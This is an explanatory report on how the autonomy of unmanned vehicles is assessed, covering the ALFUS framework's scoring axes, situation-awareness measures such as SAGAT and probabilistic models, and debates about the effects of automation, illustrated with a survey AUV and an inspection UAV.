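For tasking, an assessor breaks the mission into tasks, subtasks and basic skills, then counts the levels and branches. A full breakdown of an Army mission runs from a division through brigades, battalions, companies and platoons to a single vehicle and its actuators. The group also proposed a shorter version with only group tasks, vehicle tasks and skills. A survey by one AUV starts at the vehicle level, so it gets a modest score for number of levels, however long it lasts.

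A task of any size also becomes more complex if it needs more kinds of knowledge, finer precision or more choices, or if its goals change quickly. One of the group's examples is a single vehicle that has to identify one person in a large city.

Collaboration ranges from none, through cooperation among a vehicle's own subsystems, to cooperation across the whole mission, where the participants understand the mission's purpose. Both example vehicles work alone and score near the bottom.

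The planning metrics include the percentage of the mission that the system can perform without a prepared plan, and the quality of its plans compared with an operator's. Engineers could use the second metric to test the AUV's replanning by giving the same low-battery problem to the software and to an experienced surveyor. If the surveyor saved 14 of the 20 lines and the software saved 12, the software would be 86% as effective.

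Situation awareness has two scales. The spatial scale runs from the inside of the vehicle, through its tactical surroundings, to the strategic picture. The temporal scale runs from perception through comprehension to projection. The AUV that predicts its battery will not last is at the top of the temporal scale but the bottom of the spatial one. The UAV that detects a turbine blade has a wider spatial scope, but it may not predict where the blade will be a second later. The group gives no rule for combining the two scales, so an assessor could rank either vehicle higher.

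It is also unclear whether these metrics grade the mission or the vehicle. Situation awareness belongs with mission complexity if the score measures how much awareness the mission demands. But the group describes task complexity as an "ability to handle tasking uncertainty", which is a property of the vehicle. A vehicle with poor awareness on a demanding mission would score high if the metric grades the mission and low if it grades the vehicle. The two scores agree only if the vehicle is good enough for the mission, which is often what the assessor wants to find out.

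### Environmental complexity and the solution ratio

For the environment, the group wanted a measure that would work for any vehicle. It proposed the solution ratio, the number of choices available to the vehicle divided by the number that meet the objectives of its task.

Suppose an AUV among wrecks can choose from 12 headings, one every 30 degrees, and 3 of them are safe. The ratio is 12/3 = 4. In open water all 12 headings are safe and the ratio is 1, the lowest value it can take. With one safe heading the ratio is 12, and with none the environment is infinitely complex. A disabled vehicle has no choices, so the ratio is 0/0, which the group calls undefined.

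The ratio depends on how finely the assessor divides the choices. When wrecks leave only one way out, a gap 5 degrees wide, 12 headings give a ratio of 12 if one of them points into the gap and infinity if none does. For the same wrecks, a heading every 5 degrees gives a ratio of 72.

The ratio also doesn't measure how hard it is to carry out a correct choice. In the group's example, a railway and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1, but the tunnel is much harder to drive through. The group therefore added levels of difficulty that run from unrestricted open space to a passage the vehicle cannot fit through. A bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle counts as highly restrictive.

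The ratio is hard to use because the group did not settle how large an area to count choices in, or how to convert a ratio such as 4 into a score out of 10. Its summary table also inverts the ratio, so the hardest environments have the lowest "solution/possibility ratio". For the AUV among wrecks, this would be 3/12, or 0.25. An assessor who mixed up the two versions would rank environments in the wrong order.

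Other metrics cover how fast the surroundings change and how well the system can recognise the things in them. Before settling on the solution ratio, the group tried to list every feature of an environment that might matter, including soil, weather, traffic, radio interference and enemy fire. The list depended too much on the particular vehicle, and one feature could change the effect of another. For example, a light vehicle can cross dry clay easily but may be unable to perform simple manoeuvres on it after heavy rain.

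### Turning metrics into scores

To apply ALFUS, an assessor chooses the relevant metrics, breaks the mission into subtasks and scores the lowest-level subtasks on each metric. Weighted averages of these scores then give scores for larger tasks and finally for the mission on each axis.

The group illustrated the process with a spreadsheet for a route reconnaissance mission. One subtask, moving to a standoff position, scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2. The spreadsheet calculates (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

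The spreadsheet divides by the number of metrics, whereas a normal weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. With these weights, a subtask with two perfect scores of 10 would get 11 out of 10. The group knew its weighting was unfinished. It asked whether weights should add up to a fixed number, and recommended that for the time being assessors use only 0 for irrelevant metrics and 1 for the rest.

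As on Clough's scale, an average can hide a weakness. A vehicle that can hardly perceive its surroundings probably cannot carry out complex tactics, however well it scores for tactical behaviour, so Huang and colleagues recommend using the lower of the two scores. Huang's slides compare three ways of combining the mission metrics:

- "Serial" scoring adds all the values and rescales the total to a range of 0 to 10. This is simple, but a vehicle could score 7 overall and still have very poor latency.
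- "Parallel" scoring takes the lowest value. This gives assurance, but it constrains designers too much and makes the system expensive.
- "Hybrid" scoring sorts the metrics by the steps of the OODA loop, adds the values within each step and takes the lowest of the four results. Huang ends this proposal with a question mark.

### One index for two vehicles

The example below uses illustrative scores for the survey AUV and the inspection UAV to show the effect of combining the three axes.

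| Axis | Survey AUV | Inspection UAV |
|---|---|---|
| Human independence | 9 | 5 |
| Mission complexity | 4 | 6 |
| Environmental complexity | 6 | 8 |

The AUV gets 9 for independence because nobody intervenes during the dive, though people plan its survey lines. The seabed is open, but the AUV has no satellite positioning or radio link, so its environment gets 6. The UAV scores higher for both mission and environment because it has to take precise photographs while flying in gusts beside a tower.

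| Method | Survey AUV | Inspection UAV |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Half the weight on independence | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Half the weight on mission | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Half the weight on environment | 6.25 | 6.75 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 5 |

With equal weights, both vehicles total 19. With half the weight on independence and a quarter on each of the other axes, the AUV leads by one point. The UAV leads if mission or environment gets half the weight, or if only the lowest score counts. The vehicles are the same in every row, so the index mostly reflects what the assessor chose to value. A manufacturer that chose its own weights could put either vehicle first.

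Taking the lowest score makes sense for abilities that depend on one another, such as perception and tactics. It makes less sense across the three axes, because the AUV's lowest score, 4, only means that its mission is simple, which does not limit what the vehicle can do.

An average of the axes also assumes that the steps on each scale are equal. Huang (2008), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I*, warns that they may not be, since moving between two high levels could require a large technical leap. Raising independence from 8 to 9 might take ten years of research and raising it from 3 to 4 only one, but an average counts both as the same gain. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) calls scales that divide autonomy into discrete levels, such as Clough's, "ordinal". Numbers on an ordinal scale give the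 order of the levels but not the distance between them, which an average requires.

The working group's consensus was that a single number is too simple, but an appendix to its 2007 volume explores one. Each axis gets a score from 0 to 3, and the three scores add up to a level from 0 to 9, with level 10 reserved for the ultimate goal. Using the bands in the group's summary table, the AUV gets 3 + 2 + 2 and the UAV gets 2 + 2 + 3, so both are at level 7. Level 3 is even less informative, since it could describe a highly independent system with the simplest mission and environment (3 + 0 + 0) or one slightly above the bottom on every axis (1 + 1 + 1).

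Keeping the three scores separate lets a buyer compare each one with what a job requires. The group suggested that risk grows with the gap between the required capability and the vehicle's on any axis. Suppose a harbour survey requires 7 for independence, 4 for mission and 8 for environment. Its average is 6.33, the same as the AUV's, but the AUV is two points short on environment and could hit a mooring chain.

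### What the working group left unresolved

The axes overlap, especially those for mission and environment, because every mission takes place somewhere and an environment only matters if there is a mission in it. For example, a wall in a robot's path is part of the environment, but finding a way past it is part of the mission. The group considered merging the two axes but kept them apart because three axes gave the best picture.

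Members also disagreed about whether a mission's complexity depends on human involvement. Some argued that people and machines break down a task differently, so its complexity changes with whoever performs it. Others argued that the requirements are the same for both. The axes overlap in another way for the survey AUV, because the sea blocks radio. This makes the environment more complex and also stops anyone from intervening, so one property of water raises the AUV's score on two axes.

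Workshop participants often asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot. Under the terms the group eventually adopted, it can, because the level covers only human independence and nobody controls either of them. Their contextual autonomous capability differs because their missions and environments differ.

The harder question is whether the scores are absolute or relative to a class of vehicle. If they are absolute, a ground vehicle might lose points because it cannot fly. If they are relative, an assessor has to decide whether to class vehicles by domain, size, environment or mission, and how finely to divide each class. Size also complicates scoring, since a large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, but the small one can use a narrow bridge. The group leaned towards relative scores and doubted that vehicles from different programmes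 could always be compared. With relative scores, the AUV's 6.33 and the UAV's 6.33 could hardly be compared, because the 6 for a seabed and the 8 for a wind turbine would be on different scales.

The group also considered a fourth axis for the machine's hardware, since a faster processor, a better camera or a longer arm can make harder missions possible. It thought the existing metrics might already capture the hardware's effect, and left the question open.

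Grading a vehicle from its missions is also difficult. To average the grade over all its missions, assessors would have to break down every mission in every environment, which the group said would take enormous effort. A vehicle's scores can also change during a mission. For example, the UAV's operator may do nothing for ten minutes and then steer continuously in a gust.

Huang lists as unresolved whether to add to the group's modes of operation a "scripted operation" mode, in which a machine runs a preloaded sequence and does not adapt to changes. The survey AUV, which counts as fully autonomous, does almost exactly this until its battery runs low.

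### ALFUS in use

One team used ALFUS in a field test before the ALFUS group had published its metrics. In October 2005, two US Army organisations tested a robot that finds and marks landmines, as Walton, Bruemmer and colleagues report in *Developing an Intelligent and Integrated Unmanned Ground Vehicle System*. The robot combined a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle with Idaho National Laboratory control software. On a dirt road with anti-tank mines buried 15 to 20 cm deep, it marked 124 of 131 mines (95%) and took less than six minutes on average. The Idaho team also used ALFUS ratings and treated a higher average of the three ratings as better autonomous performance.

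The seven missed mines matter more than any average to soldiers who have to walk down that road. ALFUS could help them judge whether the 95% figure would hold elsewhere, such as on rougher ground or with less supervision, but only if they could see the separate scores for mission, environment and human independence.

In 2007, engineers at Southwest Research Institute in Texas graded eight ground vehicles on the three axes, with guidance from members of the working group. The last two columns below are calculated from their scores.

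| Vehicle | Mission | Environment | Independence | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavLab 5, a minivan that steered itself across the US | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17 | 4 |
| ARGO, a car that followed lanes around Italy | 4 | 7 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Automated bus for Houston | 5 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| CyberCar, an urban shuttle | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| Spirit, a Mars rover | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 | 6 |
| XUV Demo III, a military scout vehicle | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 | 6 |
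| Crusher, a heavy off-road military vehicle | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| Stanley, winner of a 2005 desert race | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

The sums are all between 17 and 21. CyberCar, the XUV and Crusher tie at 21, although CyberCar carries passengers along restricted lanes and the other two drive across rough country. The separate scores and the lowest score both distinguish them.

Some of the independence scores can be checked against the group's time bands. ARGO drove itself 94% of the time, leaving 6% for the driver. That puts it at the edge of levels 7 to 9, consistent with its score of 8. NavLab 5 steered itself for 98.2% of a 3,000-mile trip, but the researchers worked the throttle and brake, so a 6 is plausible. Stanley got 10 because nobody intervened on the 132-mile course except to pause it twice. However, the race organisers had specified the route in advance, so its 10, like the survey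 AUV's 9, depends on whether planning by people before the start should count.

The environment scores are less convincing. NavLab 5 got a 7 for American roads, the same score Spirit got for Mars. The engineers described their grades as subjective and did not break the missions into subtasks, as the group's process requires. They also found it hard to separate mission from environment, which supports the group's worry about overlap.

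Baker and Phillips expect the complexity of the system, environment and task to rise with the level of autonomy. Among these eight vehicles, however, the most independent tend to have simpler missions and environments. The three that score 10 for independence average 9.7 for mission and environment added together, while the other five average 12.2. The engineers similarly concluded that a challenge on one axis usually requires simplification on the others, and thought that simple missions and surroundings probably explained the high independence scores. Eight hand-picked vehicles with subjective grades are weak evidence of a general rule, but the explanation is plausible, because the easiest way to remove the operator is to first remove the hard parts of the job.

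Standards bodies adopted the terminology sooner than the scores. Huang reports that by 2008, ASTM standards for search-and-rescue robots, unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles had adopted or referenced the group's definitions to a significant extent. Huang's slides also show how a buyer could use the axes to write a specification, for example: the system must succeed 90% of the time in fields and sparse forest, tolerate communication dropouts of up to 20 seconds, need intervention at a frequency of 20%, and have one operator with six months' training. Engineers can test each requirement without calculating a level.

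In January 2008 the group joined SAE, the engineering society that also publishes the levels for cars, as a committee on performance measures for unmanned systems. Much of the 2007 volume was still provisional, and later researchers have adapted the three axes. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* applies a version that the group had only explored in an appendix, which scores each axis from 0 to 3, to military missions. *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011) argues that existing models need extensive operational testing and give a result for only one mission and environment, and it proposes testing the vehicle's components instead.

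The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) ranks the autonomy of small drones by mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence, and notes the similarity to ALFUS. Testers collect data on each axis during a mission and can add or remove features to suit the mission. This avoids relying on the ALFUS group's unfinished list of universal metrics, but rankings from teams that choose different features can't be compared directly.

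## Situation awareness of the operator and of the vehicle

ALFUS includes situation awareness in mission complexity, and the Air Force scale has a column for it. Some of the theory behind the term also applies to a vehicle's software, but some depends on how human attention and memory work.

### Endsley's theory

The engineer Mica Endsley developed the most widely used theory of situation awareness, which appears in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). She describes situation awareness as a person's state of knowledge about changing surroundings, with the same three parts that NIST lists. For the inspection UAV's operator, perception is reading 40% on the battery gauge, comprehension is realising that 40% will not cover both the last blade and the flight home, and projection is expecting the low-battery alarm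 in four minutes.

The theory separates this state of knowledge from the process of acquiring it and from the decisions that follow. Two operators can read the same displays in the same order and reach different conclusions, for example because only one of them has seen a motor overheat before. An operator with accurate awareness can still decide badly. Endsley cites a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6% of cases involved a poor decision by a crew that seemed to have adequate awareness. Poor awareness often does no harm, since a disoriented pilot has more room to recover at high altitude than near the ground. Good awareness therefore makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers can't reliably infer awareness from results alone.

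Attention and working memory limit how much anyone can take in. Experienced operators work around these limits using mental models of how a system behaves. These models help them focus on the readings that matter and predict what will happen next. They can also include patterns of typical situations, some with a ready-made response, so an operator who recognises such a pattern can act almost at once. However, people tend to see what they expect, and operators following a well-practised routine have little attention left for anything outside it.

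Endsley treats workload as separate from situation awareness. An operator can be busy and have excellent awareness, or can watch a quiet screen for hours with little to do and have little idea of what is going on.

### Freezing a simulation to ask questions

Because performance is only indirect evidence, Endsley devised a direct test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). It works like this:

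1. The researchers analyse the job, list what the operator needs to know at all three levels, and write a question for each item.
2. Participants practise, usually through three to five freezes, until they are comfortable with the questions.
3. During a trial, the researchers freeze the simulation at a random moment and blank the displays. They leave the first three to five minutes alone so that participants can build up a picture, and keep freezes at least a minute apart.
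4. Participants answer a random selection of the questions without talking to one another, and guess if they are unsure. The simulation resumes after a fixed time, such as two minutes.
5. The researchers compare the answers with the values the computer recorded. For questions the computer can't answer, mostly about comprehension and projection, an expert who has all the information supplies the correct answer. An answer counts as right if it falls within a tolerance, such as 10 miles an hour for ground speed, and a missing answer counts as wrong.
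6. They repeat this until they have about 30 to 60 answers to each question for each design they are testing.

For the inspection UAV, researchers might ask operators how far away the nearest blade is, whether the wind makes the next position unsafe, and where the aircraft will be in ten seconds. If operators answer 22 of 40 questions about blade distance correctly with one display and 31 of 40 with another, they score 55% and 78%. The researchers also have to ask about the rest of the situation, such as the battery, because the second display may have drawn attention away from it.

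The freezes may change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions the pilots knew there would be no freeze, in a third they expected one that never came, and in a third they expected one and got it. The number of enemy aircraft they shot down was almost identical in all three conditions (p = 0.86). They died slightly more often when an expected freeze did not come, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The result is reassuring but weak, because there were only six pilots and the analysis treated the 15 missions each of them flew as separate observations.

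Charles Billings of Ohio State University, in a commentary for Garland and Endsley, objected that situation awareness is an abstraction and therefore cannot be measured. He also warned against using it to explain human error, because the error is itself the evidence of poor awareness, which makes the explanation circular. He accepted, however, that researchers can evaluate what an operator knows about the relevant features of a situation. SAGAT evaluates this knowledge, so the dispute is mostly about whether the answers to its separate questions can be combined into a single quantity.

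### What the term means for a vehicle

The three levels translate fairly easily into software functions. These are the functions that would count for the two example vehicles:

| Level | Inspection UAV | Survey AUV |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detecting something solid four metres ahead | Measuring battery charge, depth and speed |
| Comprehension | Classifying the object as a turbine blade that blocks the route | Working out that the remaining lines need more energy than the battery holds |
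| Projection | Predicting where the blade will be in a second | Predicting the charge left after each possible shortened survey |

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) also applies the three levels of situation awareness, perception, comprehension and projection, to cars. Perception covers detecting and tracking objects. To illustrate comprehension, the paper compares two scenes with the same amount of free road ahead. In the first, a car passes a motorway traffic jam in an empty lane. In the second, school has just finished, a school bus is waiting on the left, and children may step out between parked cars on the right. A map of free space looks much the same in both scenes, but only the first road is safe at normal speed. Projection covers predicting what other road users will do.

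They also find that a car's software has no separate module for awareness. Prediction overlaps heavily with planning, because what other drivers do depends partly on what the car does. Endsley's theory, by contrast, treats awareness as a stage before the decision. *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) includes planning and decision-making in the third level of awareness. Including the decision removes one of the more useful distinctions in Endsley's theory, between misunderstanding a situation and understanding it correctly but choosing badly.

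There are good reasons to think a vehicle can literally have situation awareness. It stores estimates of its position, battery charge and surroundings, and these can be right or wrong regardless of what it does next. Engineers can check them with a method similar to SAGAT, which pauses a simulation and questions the operator. Instead of asking questions, they read the vehicle's estimates from memory and compare them with the true values, which avoids errors from forgetting or guessing. This works only for what the software stores in a readable form. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may contain no forecast that an engineer can find.

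Other parts of the theory transfer badly to vehicles. Endsley attributes human errors to limited attention, expectation and overlearned routines, while a vehicle's errors come from its sensors, its models and its designers' assumptions. People can also notice things that nobody told them to look for. The survey AUV can have a perfect estimate of its battery charge and no understanding of the seabed below it. Describing a vehicle as having "high situation awareness" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear what the vehicle is aware of.

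Ruan and colleagues report that most research on robot awareness deals with one problem at a time, such as jamming or faults, and they propose a general score. Their robot rates its surroundings from 0 to 1 on four indicators: noise in its laser readings, hazards, signs of human activity and radiation. It finds hazards by recognising warning signs, and a sign's weight falls with the square of its distance, so a sign one metre away counts four times as much as the same sign two metres away. It judges human activity from belongings, and keys or a phone count for more than a laptop because people usually carry them on their bodies. The robot combines the four ratings, with extra weight on the highest, into one score for how much is going on around it.

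The team tested the score on a wheeled robot in a mock disaster site, and it changed as the surroundings changed. It could help a busy supervisor decide which robot to look at first. It is an incomplete measure of awareness, though, because it depends on the scene and not on how accurately the robot perceives it, so a robot that mistakes a pile of rubbish for phones and keys would get a high score.

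### Dividing awareness between operator and vehicle

In most operations, people and vehicle each hold part of the picture. In a 2007 paper, Adams defined the awareness of the whole system as everything known to the vehicle or to at least one member of the human team. McAree, Aitken and Veres (2017), in *Quantifying situation awareness for small unmanned aircraft*, turn this into a checklist for small UAVs with four elements:

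- the aircraft's internal condition, including its battery, mission plan, sensors and actuators;
- its position;
- the air around it, including traffic, airspace restrictions and weather;
- the ground below, including fixed and moving obstacles and restricted areas.

An aircraft that a pilot and an observer can see passes this check easily. If satellite positioning fails, the aircraft can no longer determine its position, but the two people can still see where it is. McAree and colleagues point out that the UK Civil Aviation Authority approves flights within sight on much the same logic. The pilot's qualification covers the aircraft's position and the air around it, the site assessment covers the ground, and the pre-flight inspection covers the aircraft's condition.

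The checklist is misleading when the aircraft flies out of sight. If the aircraft sends all its data to the operator over a radio link, the operator's knowledge of its position is only a copy of the aircraft's own estimate, so one satellite navigation failure removes both. By the checklist, the system still appears to have a complete backup, because the operator and the aircraft both hold all four elements.

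Drury, Riek and Rackliffe (2006), in *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness*, divide awareness by role instead. They observed and interviewed UAV operators and adapted an earlier definition of awareness between people and robots, which they used to examine what operators of the Desert Hawk UAV were aware of. Their definition covers the operator, air traffic controllers and the pilots of nearby crewed aircraft, who need different information about the same UAV. A helicopter pilot needs to know where it will be in the next minute, but can usually ignore its battery level. Adams's definition would not reveal that the helicopter's pilot was unaware of the UAV, because it would count the system as aware of the helicopter if the UAV's operator had seen it.

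### A probability of losing awareness

McAree and colleagues replaced the checklist with probabilities, so that they could compare flights beyond the operator's sight with ordinary flights within it. For each element, they calculate the chance that the system loses adequate awareness. The assessor has to define "adequate", for example as knowing the position to within 5 metres horizontally and 20 feet vertically. The formula, in words, is:

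P(loss) = P(vehicle loses it) + P(vehicle has it) × [P(operator loses it, link working) × P(link working) + P(operator loses it, link down) × P(link down)]

One example is a UAV with one operator and one radio link, flying in good weather with no ground hazards or airspace restrictions. The link and satellite positioning are each assumed to fail one time in 1,000, and each on-board monitoring device one time in a million. If the link fails, an operator who can see the aircraft still has some awareness and misjudges its position only one time in 1,000, while an operator who cannot see it has no awareness of its situation.

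For position beyond sight, this gives 0.001 + 0.999 × (0.000001 × 0.999 + 1 × 0.001), or about 0.002. The same calculation applies to the other elements.

| Element | Within sight | Beyond sight |
|---|---|---|
| Internal condition | 0.00076 | 0.0017 |
| Position | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Air traffic | 0.000002 | 0.0010 |
| Sum (upper bound) | 0.00176 | 0.0047 |

The chance of losing awareness is therefore 2.67 times as high beyond sight, an increase of 167%, not the 267% that McAree and colleagues report. The inputs are unmeasured and have no stated time period, so the figures can't show how often an operator would lose track of an aircraft in practice. Some inputs also look optimistic, especially the one-in-a-million chance that an operator misses other air traffic.

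The method is useful because it shows where the risk comes from, which here is mostly the single radio link. The sum overstates the risk, because one broken link removes all three elements at once and adding the rows counts that failure three times. Counting it once gives about 0.0027, or 1.5 times the risk within sight. McAree and colleagues give a formula for such overlaps but leave the calculation to the designers of each aircraft.

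A larger problem is that the formula reverses Adams's rule. Adams counts an element as known if either the vehicle or a person knows it, while the formula counts it as lost if either of them loses it. With the same inputs, Adams's rule would put the chance of losing the position within sight at about one in a million, because satellite positioning and the operator's eyesight would both have to fail. Beyond sight, the chance would be one in 1,000, because a satellite failure would be enough. The risk of losing the position would therefore be 1,000 times higher beyond sight, compared with only twice as high under the published formula.

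The choice of rule therefore matters far more than the exact inputs. Adams's rule suits a pilot who can see the aircraft and fly it home by hand, while the stricter rule suits a task that needs both parties, such as an operator approving a route that the aircraft has worked out. Using the stricter rule for everything could also overstate the benefit of a simple fix, such as the backup radio link that McAree and colleagues recommend. With a second, independent link, their formula gives about 0.0017 for flight beyond sight, slightly better than for flight within sight, although the operator would still have no way to find the aircraft if satellite positioning failed.

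### A narrow view in the air and none under water

The inspection UAV's operator has live video, but a forward camera with an 80-degree field of view leaves 280 degrees of the horizon unseen. Someone standing near the turbine could hear the wind and see the whole rotor. The form of the data also matters. McAree and colleagues note that an operator may struggle to interpret a text readout of latitude, longitude and altitude, and would be much less likely to lose track of the aircraft with a moving map.

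The survey AUV's crew see nothing until it surfaces. While it is submerged, the chance that the link works is zero in the formula and the operators lose every element, so the chance of losing awareness is 1 however good the AUV is. Under Adams's rule, the crew add nothing about the vehicle's current state, so the system's awareness is the AUV's own.

Neither result accounts for the crew's knowledge of the plan. If the AUV runs 20 lines in eight hours, each line takes 24 minutes, so after four hours the crew expect it to start the eleventh. In Endsley's terms, they can project the AUV's progress without perceiving it. But if the AUV drops six lines to save its battery, the crew's projection becomes wrong and nothing on the ship shows the change. The vehicle could surface more than two hours early and drift with nobody looking for it. The AUV's ability to replan improves its awareness of its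 own energy but makes the crew's awareness of the AUV worse. A message of a few bytes giving the current line number would mostly solve this, and even the slow acoustic link on Durrant and colleagues' low-cost AUV could carry it.

### What automation does to the operator's awareness

A UAV operator can stay in contact with the vehicle, so the concern is whether they keep paying attention. Endsley and Kaber found that people recover less well from a failure if they were not carrying out the actions themselves, an example of what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

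*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) answers critics of the group's work. It defends the claim, from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps while it works but does more damage when it fails, partly because operators have lost awareness. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage.

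The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated a rank correlation with each outcome, from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for performance when the automation worked and −0.34 for performance when people had to take over. For situation awareness, which eleven of the experiments measured, it was −0.29 with a p-value of 0.049, so the loss of awareness is only just statistically significant. Awareness fell with more automation in five of these experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's. One of the four that found no change, by Calhoun and colleagues in 2009, used a UAV routing task.

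The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The inspection UAV is just past this point when it proposes a new route and waits for approval. The operator can approve the route without studying the obstacles, which they would need to do if they had to choose the route themselves.

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of the claim with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews in each counterbalanced condition ran test procedures, either manually or with a computerised system at one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not handle the fault significantly worse, and their awareness scores were higher. Jamieson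 and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems. Their doubts predate this study. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists simulator studies on automation going back to 1997. In a response to another critic, they also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make simple laboratory tasks a poor guide to them.

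Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed while the automation kept working, so the experiment did not test what happens when the automation itself fails. They also criticise the awareness score for measuring whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what those readings were at the time. Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference, and nobody measured routine performance. The operators' own ratings did show a trend towards out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

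The first objection is the most useful for unmanned vehicles because it separates failures of the vehicle from failures of its automation. If a rotor is damaged while the flight software still works, more automation may well help the operator, as it seems to have done in the power plant. If the obstacle detector misses a guy wire, the operator has to notice the error, and the laboratory evidence suggests that people are worse at this when they have handed over more of the work. More automation also has benefits that awareness scores don't measure. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe found that people in a complex control environment reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that their performance varied least at the highest level of automation.

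### Combining both kinds of awareness in a risk model

*A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, by Thieme and Utne of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), includes the awareness of the vehicle and of its operators in a single model for AUVs. The model is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows connect factors to those they influence. Each factor has a table that gives the probability of its states for every combination of states of the factors that influence it. The final factor, "human autonomy collaboration", is adequate if the crew and the AUV together are likely to do the mission well, and inadequate otherwise.

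The vehicle's awareness has three states based on Endsley's levels. It is low if the AUV has only basic perception, medium if it can interpret and rank what it perceives, and high if it can also predict. The vehicle's awareness and the reliability of its functions count equally in determining how well the autonomous functions perform. If awareness is low and reliability is medium, the chance of low performance is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475.

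The operators' awareness depends on their trust in the system, workload, training and communication with one another, and on the feedback and delay of the AUV's messages. This awareness affects the operators' performance, as do factors such as fatigue and experience. The performance of the operators and the vehicle is weighted according to Endsley and Kaber's ten levels of automation. At level 1, the operators' performance counts for 95% and the vehicle's for 5%, and at level 10 these weights are reversed.

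Thieme and Utne applied the model to a REMUS 100, an AUV that their university uses to survey Norwegian fjords on missions of four to five hours. They placed the vehicle at level 7, which gives it a weight of 65%, and rated its situation awareness as most likely medium. They calculated a 71.5% chance of adequate collaboration, which would rise to 95.1% with every adjustable factor in its best state and fall to 23.4% with every one in its worst.

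The vehicle's reliability and awareness had the most influence. Reducing either one to its worst state cut the chance of adequate collaboration by more than 25%. Improving the vehicle's awareness to include prediction added only 4.4 percentage points, less than the 5.8 points from giving the operators the best training. In this model, keeping a basic understanding of the surroundings therefore matters more for this AUV than adding prediction. That result partly reflects the tables chosen for the model, which treat medium performance as adequate 90% of the time and high performance as adequate 99% of the time, leaving little to gain.

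Thieme and Utne acknowledge that they had little data. The ratings of training and experience came from two operators after 12 missions, and several other inputs are assumptions. They could not check the predictions against real missions. The model also leaves out the direct effects of weather and sea state.

The choice of level is the most questionable part of the calculation. At level 7, the computer generates options and a person selects one, which describes planning on the ship reasonably well. During the dive nobody selects anything, so an assessor could argue for level 10. Changing only the weights to those for level 10 raises the chance of adequate collaboration to about 78% for the same AUV and crew, because the inexperienced crew then has almost no weight in the result.

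## Cognition and the assessment of underwater vehicles

In the literature on unmanned vehicles, cognition means the functions between sensing and acting, such as interpreting data, reasoning, planning and deciding. A crew cannot perform these functions for an AUV while it is submerged and out of contact. The National Research Council sorts unmanned systems into three types, which differ mainly in who or what performs these functions. A scripted system, such as a guided bomb, follows a plan that people prepared and has no contact with them after launch. In a supervised system, operators use a communications link to make decisions, interpret sensor data, diagnose problems and coordinate with other vehicles. In an intelligent system, software performs those four tasks.

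The inspection UAV is a supervised system. The survey AUV is a scripted system until its battery runs low, and even then it does only one of the four jobs, making decisions.

Suppose the AUV's sonar fails after eight of its 20 lines. The software has no response to this, so the AUV runs the other 12 lines and surfaces 4.8 hours later with no data from them. A more capable AUV would detect the missing echoes and return early. Neither vehicle needed human intervention, so both would get a perfect score on ALFUS's ratio of intervention time to mission time.

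The ratio is somewhat informative for aerial vehicles. Operators often take over a UAV because its software has reached its limit, so interventions roughly track the software's failures. Under water, the same failures lead to missing data or a lost vehicle, and the intervention count stays at zero.

*Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review of AUV and UAV software, states that an AUV cannot accurately estimate conditions beyond the range of its sensors. It therefore has to start with incomplete information and revise its plan as it learns more.

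By 2005, underwater vehicles had, out of necessity, moved ahead of aircraft in some kinds of cognition. The National Research Council found that few unmanned vehicles could replan a mission after an unexpected event, but that underwater vehicles had advanced the state of the art. They were also almost the only unmanned vehicles that could classify targets or build maps of mines. Fault handling was less advanced, as built-in tests mostly helped with maintenance and only occasionally led a vehicle to reconfigure itself or change its plan.

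### Criteria made for the sea

According to its abstract, *Autonomy-assessment criteria for underwater vehicles* (Insaurralde and Lane, 2012) found no common agreement on which aspects determine an AUV's level of autonomy. The paper reviews the capabilities assessed in other kinds of unmanned vehicle, uses them as the basis for underwater criteria and possible metrics, and applies the criteria to a generic AUV. This can show how to carry out an assessment, but not whether AUVs with high scores complete more missions, because a generic vehicle has no missions to check.

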